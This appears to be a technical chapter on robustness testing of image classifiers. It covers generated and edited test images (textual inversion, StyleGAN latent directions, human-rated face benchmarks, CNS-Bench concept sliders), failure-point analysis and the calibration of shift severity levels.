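Some changes are worth making with two methods. For example, a tester can move a dog from a lawn to a snowy field by using a mask to replace only the background, or by using a text instruction that also puts snow on the dog's coat. Comparing the two versions of the same photograph separates the effect of the background from the effect of the snow on the dog.

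## Generating new images from prompts or latent codes

Editing limits a test to versions of existing photographs. A tester who wants a thousand kinds of object in twenty or so conditions, or faces that belong to no real person, can instead generate every image from scratch. In the notation $x = g(y, a, u)$, the tester chooses the label $y$ and the attribute $a$, and the generator supplies a new $u$ for each image, which includes the lighting, viewpoint and setting.

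Because the images no longer come in matched pairs, the test needs more of them for the same precision, a little over four times as many in the earlier example of a 4-point drop. Generating that many is practical. A larger test doesn't help if the generator consistently draws a class differently from the classifier's training photographs. Every image then contains a *confounding change*, an unrequested change in content that accompanies the requested one.

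### Plain prompts

The simplest method is to put the class name in a prompt, such as "a photo of a plate in the grass". Stable Diffusion, the openly available latent diffusion model that most of these tests use, learned the word "plate" from captioned pictures on the web, while an ImageNet classifier learned the class from the photographs ImageNet labels as plates. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found that the generator's images of a class often differ from ImageNet's. For example, the generator may produce another subspecies of wolf, or an arch bridge with different columns. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them and the generator's are nearly always empty, so a classifier that fails on "a plate in the grass" may be failing because the plate is empty, not because it is in the grass.

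Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, measured the effect of such differences across all of ImageNet. They generated 50,000 images from class names and 80 sentence templates, without singling out any nuisance attribute. Four classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 17 to 23 points lower on these images than on the real validation photographs. Some templates describe sketches and other renditions, so part of the drop comes from style.

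One model in the comparison, CLIP used without any ImageNet training, did 3.6 points better on the generated images. It labels a picture by finding the class name that fits best. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts, so the generator and this classifier represent each class in much the same way. CLIP's gain is therefore poor evidence that it is more robust than the other models.

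Bansal and Grover also trained a classifier on both real and generated images, and its predictions matched the labels of 89.0 per cent of the generated test images. The images evidently carry consistent information about their classes, but the labels could still be wrong, because a classifier can learn a generator's incorrect depiction of a class as easily as a correct one.

If a tester compared generated snow scenes with ImageNet photographs, the whole accuracy gap between generated images and photographs would be counted as an effect of snow. The comparison images should come from the same generator, with a prompt that leaves out the snow. Even then, the effect of an added feature is hard to measure for a class whose generated images match the photographs poorly. If the classifier already fails on most generated plates without grass, adding grass can hardly lower its accuracy further.

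### Textual inversion and ImageNet*

Vendrow and colleagues reduce the mismatch by giving the generator a new word for each ImageNet class. The method, textual inversion, comes from Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, who used it to put a particular toy or teapot into new scenes. It relies on the way a text encoder handles a prompt. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. A new vector can therefore act as a new word. To find it, the program proceeds as follows:

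1. Choose a placeholder, written $S_*$, and start its vector $v$ at the vector of an ordinary word such as "cat".
2. Take one of the example images, compress it to its latent code $z$ and add noise up to a random step $t$.
3. Put the placeholder into a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of $S_*$", and let the network predict the noise.
4. Adjust $v$ to make the prediction more accurate, and repeat with another image.

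The quantity to minimise is the generator's ordinary training loss:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z, p, \epsilon, t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t, t, c(p, v)\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ is a randomly chosen prompt template and $c(p, v)$ is the text encoder's output when the placeholder has the vector $v$. The weights of the encoder and the denoising network stay frozen, so the generator keeps what it had learned about snow, beaches and oil paint, and prompts can combine the new word with any of them.

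Gal and colleagues trained a token on three to five pictures of one object for 5,000 steps. Vendrow and colleagues trained each token on all the training images of a class for 3,000 steps, using the Adam optimiser with a constant learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.01. They did this for all 1,000 classes and released the tokens as ImageNet*. Anyone can download these tokens and use them in prompts without repeating the three million training steps.

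The method helps most when the class name gives the generator little information. Vendrow and colleagues also learned tokens for a dataset of aircraft types with labels such as "E-170". They started every token from the vector for "airplane", because starting from the label itself could have misdirected the search.

With the ImageNet tokens they built a benchmark of 23 changes, apparently with 50,000 images for each, or 50 per class:

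| Kind of change | Versions | Form of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Background | grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks | "A photo of a $S_*$ in the grass" |
| Weather | snow, rain, fog | "A photo of a $S_*$ in the snow" |
| Lighting | bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio lighting | "A photo of a $S_*$ at dusk" |
| Colour | blue, green, red, yellow, orange | "A photo of a blue $S_*$" |
| Accompanying object | a person, a flower | "A photo of a person and a $S_*$" |
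| Style | oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery | "An embroidery of a $S_*$" |

The comparison images come from the same tokens with the bare prompt "A photo of a $S_*$". A CLIP filter then removes images that seem to lack the object or the change.

Using the same prompt phrase for a thousand classes affects some classes more than others. A teapot is rarely found in water, but a shark normally is, and a snowplough is expected in snow. The average drop in accuracy over all classes therefore understates the effect on classes that rarely appear in the prompted surroundings. The colour prompts have a different problem, because a blue goldfinch lacks one of the features people use to identify it.

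Vendrow and colleagues compared their ImageNet* images with pictures a tester could find online. For five of the changes, they asked crowd workers to look at grids of 48 pictures and mark those that showed a given class or change. Workers found both the object and the change more often in the ImageNet* images than in pictures from Bing. Pictures retrieved from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, were about as good at showing the change but more often lacked the object. Searching fails for rare combinations because the right photograph may not exist.

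A learned token is a single vector trained to reconstruct over a thousand varied photographs, so it can encode anything that helps to reconstruct them, including an object's usual surroundings. If most photographs of a bird show it among leaves, the token may add leaves to the generated images, just as the plate token adds food. This is desirable in the comparison images, which should look like ImageNet, but it works against a prompt for open water.

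Retraining the whole generator gives it more freedom to match the dataset, but it may lose concepts it learned earlier. Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for one pass over all 1.3 million ImageNet training images. To check the match, they trained new classifiers only on generated pictures and tested them on real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 32.4 per cent with the original generator to 38.1 per cent with the fine-tuned one, still far below the 78.4 per cent reached by training on real photographs.

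### Moving along a direction in a GAN

A GAN can produce matched pairs without starting from a photograph. The tester draws a random latent code, generates a face from it, moves the code a little and generates the face again. Most of this work uses StyleGAN, a family of GANs that produce convincing pictures of one kind of subject, usually faces.

To find the direction that changes an attribute such as age, researchers generate many faces, score each for age and fit a linear model that predicts the score from the face's latent code $z$. The predicted score rises fastest along the model's normal vector $n$, so $z + \alpha n$ should be the code of an older version of the same person. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found such directions for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, using 500,000 generated faces scored by a separately trained network.

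Often something else changes too. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) gives the example of a face that acquires glasses as it ages. The cause in this case is the training data: according to *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (2021), older people in Flickr-Faces-HQ, the photographs from which StyleGAN learned, tend to wear glasses. Researchers call such attributes *entangled*. In the linear model, moving a distance $\alpha$ along the unit vector $n_j$ changes the score of another attribute $k$ by

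$$\alpha\, (n_j \cdot n_k),$$

which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular.

The usual remedy is to make the two directions perpendicular. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) does this by subtracting from the age direction its component along the glasses direction. Suppose the two unit vectors have a dot product of 0.5. Moving the code 2 units along the original age direction raises the glasses score by 1. Moving it along the corrected direction leaves the glasses score unchanged, but each unit adds 0.87 to the age score instead of 1, so the code has to move about 15 per cent further for the same ageing.

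This correction fails when two attributes share the same part of the latent space, because subtracting one also removes the other. It also assumes that the linear model holds everywhere. But *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) found that linear age directions became increasingly entangled with gender and glasses over longer distances, so the strongest changes are the most likely to be confounded.

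### Using people's ratings to correct the directions

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, dealt with entanglement by having people rate the faces. They studied which attributes cause errors in programs that classify faces as male or female. For that task, skin colour, hair length and age are nuisance attributes. The correct label is the gender that raters perceive, since a generated face doesn't belong to a real person.

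Balakrishnan and colleagues had crowd workers rate 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the picture looked, then fitted the latent directions to these ratings. They avoided using a classifier's scores because a classifier that confuses short hair with masculinity would build the same confusion into the directions. Even with human ratings, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine until the researchers made the directions perpendicular to each other.

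Balakrishnan and colleagues then generated 1,000 groups of eight faces. Each group covers all combinations of lighter and darker skin, shorter and longer hair, and male and female appearance, with the rest of the face roughly constant. Workers rated all 8,000 faces too, and the researchers used those ratings instead of the values the generator was supposed to produce. After removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 images.

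The second round of ratings made it possible to adjust for changes that nobody had requested. In its simplest form, the adjustment fits the error $e_i$ on image $i$ to all the rated attributes $x_{ij}$ together:

$$e_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much attribute $j$ changes the error when the other attributes stay the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the logistic version, which suits an error between 0 and 1. Both versions require ratings of every relevant attribute.

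Their two classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women in photographs of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, as commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all had clear effects. Their explanation is that hardly any of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs have short hair, so errors caused by women's short hair can appear to be caused by dark skin.

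The explanation is plausible, but the generator introduced two confounders. It sometimes added a beard when lengthening a man's hair, which the regression could adjust for because workers had rated facial hair. It also tended to add earrings when turning a dark-skinned man into a woman, and workers had not rated earrings. Earrings may help a classifier recognise a woman, so the result could understate a real effect of skin colour. The finding also comes from two classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, not from the commercial systems.

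Ratings make up most of the cost. The study used 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, which comes to about $6,240, or 48 cents per image. This is close to ObjectNet's wage cost per usable photograph.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The generator can make a pair's label wrong, because ageing or turning a face may make it look like somebody else. Nine people therefore judged every pair. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five to decide whether the pair counted as the same person.

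The dataset has 10,200 faces, 48,000 pairs and 555,000 ratings. Liang and colleagues used a classifier's labels, which the 2020 study had avoided, to find the directions for race and gender, and relied on the later ratings to catch mistakes. Pose needed no direction because their generator, EG3D, takes the camera angle as an input. Three research models made the fewest errors on white faces. The raters found pairs about equally similar in every group, which makes it less likely that the generator just produced less varied Black and East Asian faces. Liang and colleagues still name entanglement as a limitation, and it gets worse when several attributes change at once.

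### Searching for the attributes that change the answer

Ratings and labelled faces limit a test to attributes that somebody chose in advance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, take the directions from text instead. They subtract CLIP's vector for "a face" from its vector for "a face with eyeglasses" and translate the difference into a direction $\Delta s$ in StyleGAN's latent space. A user can list any number of attributes in words, and the program combines their directions with adjustable weights:

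$$\hat{x} = G\Big(s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\|\Delta s_i\|}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the code of the original generated image. The program changes the weights $w_i$ step by step to reduce a loss with three terms. The first falls as the classifier's output moves towards the opposite label, the second preserves the image's overall structure, and the third keeps CLIP's prediction of the true label the same. An upper limit on each weight prevents edits extreme enough to ruin the image. Running the search with one attribute at a time gives a sensitivity score for each attribute, which is the average change in the classifier's output probability.

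To check the scores, Luo and colleagues trained classifiers with known flaws. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 photographs of young people with a fringe, 10,000 of older people without one, and only 100 of each remaining combination. As expected, this classifier was most sensitive to the fringe. A second generator, trained with labels to keep attributes apart, gave the same top result but lower scores for the other attributes. Some of the sensitivity to attributes such as lipstick measured with StyleGAN may therefore come from entanglement, where editing one attribute also changes others. Luo and colleagues also used CLIP to measure entanglement, but this is a weak check because CLIP had supplied the directions.

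The share of images on which the search succeeds depends as much on the search as on the classifier. With five attributes, the program changed an age classifier's answer on 62 per cent of the images. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91 per cent. These figures are close to a worst case and cannot be compared with an accuracy drop under a fixed change.

An image's true label can also change. In a study with 34 participants, they agreed that the true label had stayed the same for 91 to 94 per cent of faces and 88 to 90 per cent of animals. The cat-or-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, but vertical pupils are part of what makes an animal look like a cat.

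### Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search procedure on GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE is an autoencoder whose compressed codes follow a roughly normal distribution, so that nearby codes give similar images. They used one generator of each kind for each of five tasks, 15 generators in all. The tasks were handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), ten kinds of animal and vehicle in tiny pictures (CIFAR-10), and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza, which counted as separate tasks.

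For each generator, the search starts from 100 codes and discards those whose image the classifier already gets wrong. It makes 25 randomly altered copies of each remaining code and scores them by

$$\sigma_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \sigma_i(x),$$

the classifier's confidence in the expected label $y$ minus its highest confidence in any other. A negative score means a misclassification, and the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the ten best codes, mixes and alters them to refill the group, and tries again, up to 250 times. If the best score hasn't improved, it doubles the size of the alterations.

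Two people, out of 364 in total, then assessed each misclassified image. Each person chose the class they saw or marked the image as showing none of the task's classes. A failure is useful only if both people judged the image valid and it still showed the expected class. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes.

| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Valid (%) | Label kept, among valid (%) | Useful failures |
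|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VAE | 99 | 74 | 49 | 36 |
| Digits | GAN | 96 | 70 | 63 | 42 |
| Digits | Diffusion | 87 | 40 | 34 | 12 |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 36 | 50 | 15 |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 23 | 18 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 31 | 33 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 32 | 23 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 62 | 69 | 37 |
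| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 100 | 64 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 84 | 32 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 94 | 56 | 46 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 80 | 75 | 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 87 | 51 | 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 100 | 86 | 63 |

The search nearly always produced a misclassification, but often by turning the picture into something else. Even for teddy bears from the diffusion model, only 46 of the 87 apparent failures were useful. With the smaller step size, the diffusion model's number of useful failures rose from 4 to 15 for house numbers but hardly changed for pizza.

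On the harder tasks, the diffusion model had an advantage unrelated to its design. It was Stable Diffusion, which was already pretrained on a vast number of web images and needed only fine-tuning, whereas the other generators learned from each task's own dataset. The inputs also differed, since the VAEs started from encoded test photographs and the other generators started from random codes. The comparison therefore supports using a large pretrained generator for realistic pictures, but it doesn't show that diffusion itself is the better method.

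Diffusion was also much slower, at about 1.9 seconds per ImageNet picture against 0.02 for the GAN. Each round used 25 pictures, and pizza took 13 rounds on average with diffusion and 48 with the GAN, so finding one failure took roughly ten minutes instead of 25 seconds. Because the alterations are random, failures from this search aren't labeled with an attribute, and somebody has to compare the two pictures to work out what changed.

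### When to generate and when to edit

An image generated from a prompt alone has no original to compare it with, so a tester can only check whether it shows the requested object and attribute. Editing a photograph allows further checks. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) edit photographs by inversion, so they can check that an edit with no change returns the original, and that changing an attribute and then changing it back does too.

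Editing is therefore better for testing a model on particular photographs, for example to find out whether evening light would make it fail on a company's own product pictures. It is also better for measuring small effects. Generating is better when suitable photographs are scarce, as with short-haired, light-skinned women in the parliamentary pictures, or when privacy rules out real faces. A GAN can produce matched pairs in such cases, but only for subjects like faces or cats, for which a good specialised generator exists.

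To survey many classes and attributes, a tester can first generate images from prompts with learned class tokens, which can cover all 23 changes with little effort. The tester can then edit real photographs for just the classes and changes where accuracy fell most.

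## Setting levels of severity

Each of the 23 changes in ImageNet* is either present or absent, so a fox is shown either with snow or without it. If a classifier loses 10 points of accuracy under "snow", the result doesn't show whether it starts to fail with a few flakes or only when snow covers half the animal. A company that wants to use the classifier in a city with mild winters needs to know how much snow causes it to fail.

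Noise can be graded by its variance, but semantic changes such as added snow have no natural unit. Snow could be graded by its depth on the ground, the number of flakes in the air or how much of the subject it hides, while painting style has no such quantity. Even where a parameter exists, it is a poor guide to what people see. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that the same increase in brightness hides objects in a bright photograph and reveals them in a dark one.

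### Settings that a tester can raise in steps

One such setting is the guidance weight, $\lambda$, in ImageNet-E. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, lost 2.0 points on the control images ($\lambda = 0$), 13.4 on images with busier backgrounds ($\lambda = 20$) and 7.3 on those with plainer backgrounds ($\lambda = -20$), although Li and colleagues had expected plain backgrounds to make objects easier to recognise. Plainer and busier backgrounds therefore need separate severity scales, both starting at $\lambda = 0$.

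Guidance can also use words. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, steer a generator with two opposite prompts, such as "brand new" and "wrecked" for a car:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_-)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the plain prompt, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the opposites, and $\eta$ is the strength. This method needs no training, but the network must run three times per step.

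The starting noise step determines how much of a photograph the generator redraws. A higher step allows a stronger edit but also more unrequested changes, so in a snow series graded this way, the images with heavier snow are also less faithful to the original scene.

Object pixel share, the percentage of the image that the object covers, comes closest to a natural unit of severity because anyone can measure it in the finished image. However, equal reductions in share do not lower accuracy equally. ResNet-50 lost 7.3 points of accuracy when the animal covered 10 per cent of the image, 10.5 at 8 per cent and 21.3 at 5 per cent. Accuracy fell by about 1.6 points for each percentage point of area removed between 10 and 8 per cent, and by about 3.6 between 8 and 5 per cent.

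A tester can also set severity by the number of edits, adding first snow, then dusk, then a person in front of the object. The count is easy to reproduce, but two mild edits may be easier for a classifier than one severe edit. Errors also accumulate with each edit, as they did with the instruction-based editors.

### Low-rank sliders

A slider is a control that changes one property of a generated picture gradually. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, build sliders with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to retrain a large network. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learns a small correction to it:

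$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Gandikota and colleagues found that the low rank also makes edits more precise, since training without the low-rank constraint changed more than the intended property and produced worse pictures.

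To train an age slider, they take the frozen model's noise predictions for a person, an old person and a young person, and combine them using the guidance formula above. The adapted model learns to predict the combined result from the plain prompt alone. $\eta$ stays fixed during training. Afterwards, the user varies $\alpha$, where zero gives the original picture and larger values give an older person. Changing one attribute can also change others, so they repeat the training prompts with different race names so that the slider changes age without changing race.

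Several sliders can be used at once because their corrections add up. Gandikota and colleagues combined more than 50 without spoiling the pictures. But Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) found in *SliderEdit++* that moving one slider can change the property that another controls, so a test with combined sliders should check each property separately.

### CNS-Bench

Dünkel and colleagues used such sliders to build CNS-Bench (continuous nuisance shifts). They first tried a simpler method, adding a growing multiple of the difference between two text embeddings. For some classes this produced unrealistic pictures, and the shift did not always get stronger as the multiple grew.

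CNS-Bench has 14 shifts. Eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Snow looks different on a fox and on a volcano, so each of 100 ImageNet classes has its own slider for each shift, 1,400 in all. With $\theta$ for the generator's original weights and $s$ for the slider value, the modified weights are

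$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

The training prompts are the class alone ($c$) and the class in the shift ($c_+$), such as "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". The objective is the mean squared error between

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x, c, t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_\theta(x, c, t) + \epsilon_\theta(x, c_+, t).$$

Dünkel and colleagues print this formula without the subtraction in Gandikota and colleagues' version. Both terms on the right estimate the same noise, so their sum is about twice as large as a noise prediction should be. Anyone who retrains the sliders should follow the released code or subtract a neutral prediction.

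The sampler takes 100 steps and applies the slider only in the last 75. The early steps determine the image's layout, so running them without the slider keeps the fox in the same place and pose as snow builds up around it. The same value of $s$ has a stronger effect when the slider is applied for more steps, so $s$ is hard to interpret without the fraction of steps that use it.

Each class and shift starts from 50 random seeds, and each seed yields a series of six pictures, one at each scale $s = 0$, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 420,000 pictures. An automatic filter flags pictures that seem to have lost their object, and the whole series is dropped if any of its pictures is flagged. This leaves 192,168 pictures, or 32,028 at each scale, so every scale covers the same scenes. Training the sliders took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the pictures took about 350.

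### Failure points

With a graded series, a tester can ask at which level a model first goes wrong. For a picture $X(s)$ of class $c$, the *failure point* of a classifier $f$ is

$$s^* = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}.$$

The *failure-point distribution* shows how many series first fail at each level. Since CNS-Bench increases the level in steps of 0.5, a failure point of 1.5 means the model was right at 1.0 and wrong at 1.5. Series that the model gets wrong at $s = 0$ and series that it never gets wrong each need a separate count.

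A model may also be wrong at a scale of 1.5 and right again at 2.0. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the first failure, but they describe the bars of their histogram as the number of wrongly classified images at each scale, which would count many series more than once. To match their definition, the histogram should count only first failures.

Suppose two models both label 100 pictures correctly before any snow falls, and that no failure reverses.

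| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Accuracy of model B (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 70 |
| First failures of model A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| First failures of model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | |

Both models average 70 per cent and pass an average of 3.5 levels per picture, but their failures are distributed differently. Model A's failures increase steadily with severity, while model B starts failing on three quarters of the pictures at level 4. Model B is the better choice where levels 1 to 3 make up more than 60 per cent of snowy pictures, and model A is better where they make up less. This assumes that levels 1 to 3 are as common as each other, and that the higher levels are as common as each other.

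### What CNS-Bench found

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that, under the painting style, the ranking of models changed with the scale. A standard vision transformer (ViT), which splits a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others, did better than the other architectures at low scales and worse at high ones. Dünkel and colleagues treated two models as tied if their one-sigma confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be chance. Rankings also changed between levels of the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C, so generated pictures are not the cause of the changes.

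Failures increased gradually under the snow shift, while most failures under the cartoon-style shift came near scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may switch to the label "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, the models may be classifying the style correctly rather than failing to recognize the object.

To summarise each model in one number, they used the relative corruption error. For one shift, with $E_s$ for the error rate at scale $s$, it is

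$$\frac{\sum_s \big(E^{f}_{s} - E^{f}_{0}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{0}\big)},$$

averaged over the 14 shifts. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 1 by definition, and lower is better. The models in the table have broadly similar numbers of parameters.

| Model | Type and training | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model, which scans the patches in sequence | 0.574 |
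| DeiT3 | Vision transformer with a modern training recipe | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Modern convolutional network | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Older convolutional network | 0.790 |
| ViT | Vision transformer with labels from ImageNet only | 0.926 |
| ViT, more labels | Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| ViT, MAE | Pre-training without labels, by filling in hidden patches | 0.732 |
| ViT, MoCo v3 | Pre-training without labels, by matching views of one image | 0.669 |
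| ViT, DINO v1 | Pre-training without labels, by matching views of one image | 0.636 or 0.676 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one state-space model whose average accuracy was at most about 1 point above DeiT3's at any scale. The training recipe seems to matter more than the architecture. DeiT3 and ViT have nearly the same architecture, but their scores differ more than the scores of any two architectures with modern training.

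Pre-training without labels also helped, but it is unclear which method worked best because the paper gives DINO v1 two different scores, one better than MoCo v3's and one worse. The paper also states that DINO v1's accuracy drops by 4 points at the highest scale, but its figures show a drop of 7 points, from 91 to 84 per cent.

Accuracy on the unshifted images explains some of the differences between models. Larger versions of DeiT3 mostly scored better, but once Dünkel and colleagues controlled for that accuracy, the larger size gave no further benefit. After a similar correction, ConvNeXt scored higher than DeiT3.

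### Why equal slider values are not equal severities

A slider value multiplies a correction whose size depends on training. If another training run produced a correction twice as large, $s = 1$ would have the effect that $s = 2$ has now:

$$s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}} = \tfrac{s}{2}\,(2\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}})$$

Corrections may differ in strength between the snow and cartoon sliders, and between the snow sliders for foxes and volcanoes. Zarei and colleagues note that longer training can make a slider behave more like a switch than a dial.

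Even for pixel corruptions, labels such as "low" and "high" don't reliably indicate how much a model's performance will drop. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. On average, a low level of glass blur lowered their scores by 8.1 points, while a high level of darkening lowered them by only 1.6.

The concentration of cartoon failures near 1.5 doesn't show that cartoons are harder than snow. It may not show that the classifiers fail abruptly either, because the pictures themselves may change abruptly between 1.0 and 1.5. Comparing two models on the same shift is safer, since both are tested on the same pictures. Under the painting style, for example, ConvNeXt's failures rose sharply at 1.5 while DeiT3's rose gradually, and that difference comes from the models.

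People's judgements of the CNS-Bench pictures give some idea of what the slider values mean. The second column of the table comes from a user study of the final benchmark. The third comes from a separate set of snow and cartoon pictures that had not yet been through the final filter.

| Slider value | Shift clearly visible (%) | Object still clearly recognisable (%) | Accuracy of ResNet-50 on the benchmark (%) |
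|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 | 98 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 92 | 85 |
| 2.0 | 76 | 84 | 80 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 71 | 72 |

ResNet-50 scored 91 per cent without any shift and 2 points lower at scale 1.0. That drop is weak evidence of how the model handles light snow or a faint cartoon style, because three quarters of the pictures at that scale showed no clear shift. At 2.5 the shift was usually clear, but many objects were no longer recognisable in the unfiltered pictures, so the useful range is narrower than the slider's full range.

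### Calibrating the levels

Calibration replaces slider values with severity levels that match what people see. A tester can calibrate on a small pilot set for each shift, and ideally for each group of similar classes.

1. **Generate a fine series.** Take about 30 scenes and raise the slider in small steps, well past the expected maximum. Ezra and colleagues used 30 samples at 13 values per concept, and found that concepts stop changing at very different values.
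2. **Measure the feature distance from the source.** A network turns both pictures into vectors and compares them. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, use a network called DreamSim because it agreed best with people's judgements of how much an edit had changed a picture.
3. **Check that the change keeps growing.** Discard or repair any series that reverses.
4. **Ask people to rate the strength.** Show the pictures in random order and ask how heavy the snow is, or which of two pictures has more of it.
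5. **Find the stopping point.** Ask other people to name the object, and end the scale where they no longer recognise it as reliably as in the source.
6. **Choose new slider values** that divide the remaining range into equal steps of rated strength. If ratings are too few, use feature distance.

The distance in step 2 reveals stretches where the picture hardly changes and others where it changes suddenly. It can't tell whether the extra change is snow, however, because a new tree also increases it. The check in step 3 therefore needs a measure of the requested property as well. *FlowSlider* (2026) counts a step as a success only if the picture matches the target text at least as well as before and lies at least as far from the source:

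$$\text{Mono} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{k+1} \ge a_k \;\text{ and }\; d_{k+1} \ge d_k\big]$$

$K$ is the number of slider values, $a_k$ is the similarity between picture and text, and $d_k$ is the distance from the source. In CNS-Bench, similarity to the shift's description rose in 73 per cent of steps. If steps were independent, only about one series in four or five would rise at every step. Some of the steps where it did not rise are probably errors in the similarity score, which is too coarse for small differences. Zarei and colleagues instead show vision-language models two neighbouring pictures in random order and ask which has the stronger edit. A tester could ask people the same question about doubtful cases.

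*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for finding the stopping point, developed for pixel corruptions. The researchers showed each picture for 0.2 seconds to five people, who decided whether it contained a car. They then grouped the pictures by amount of visible change and looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. To illustrate such a test, suppose people recognise 95 per cent of the source pictures. If they recognise 90 or fewer out of 100 at some level, that level is beyond the stopping point by a one-sided binomial test at the 5 per cent threshold.

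Their measure of visible change runs from 0 to 1, and people tolerated up to 0.48 for colour changes, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur. The limit for frost fell to 0.61 on the low-resolution images of CIFAR-10, so a calibration for one dataset may not suit another. The measure doesn't work for semantic changes, because it relies on the objects and layout staying the same.

Step 6 is simple interpolation. Suppose the average distance from the source, or the average rating on a suitable scale, is as follows:

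| Slider value | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

If people still recognise the object at a slider value of 2.5, five evenly spaced levels should have distances of 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.40. Interpolation puts them at slider values of about 1.07, 1.36, 1.63, 1.88 and 2.5. With the original spacing, two of the five levels would have been pictures that had hardly changed. This method works only if the distance keeps growing as the slider value increases. If the distance falls and rises again, several slider values share the same distance, and Serrano-Lozano and colleagues point out that no new spacing can fix this.

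The choice of severity levels can change which model scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's five levels of Gaussian noise contain almost no images in the milder half of the range of visible change. One model scored higher than a closely related model on those levels but lower when they covered the whole range. They fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against visible change and used the area under it as the score, so that closely spaced levels didn't count for more.

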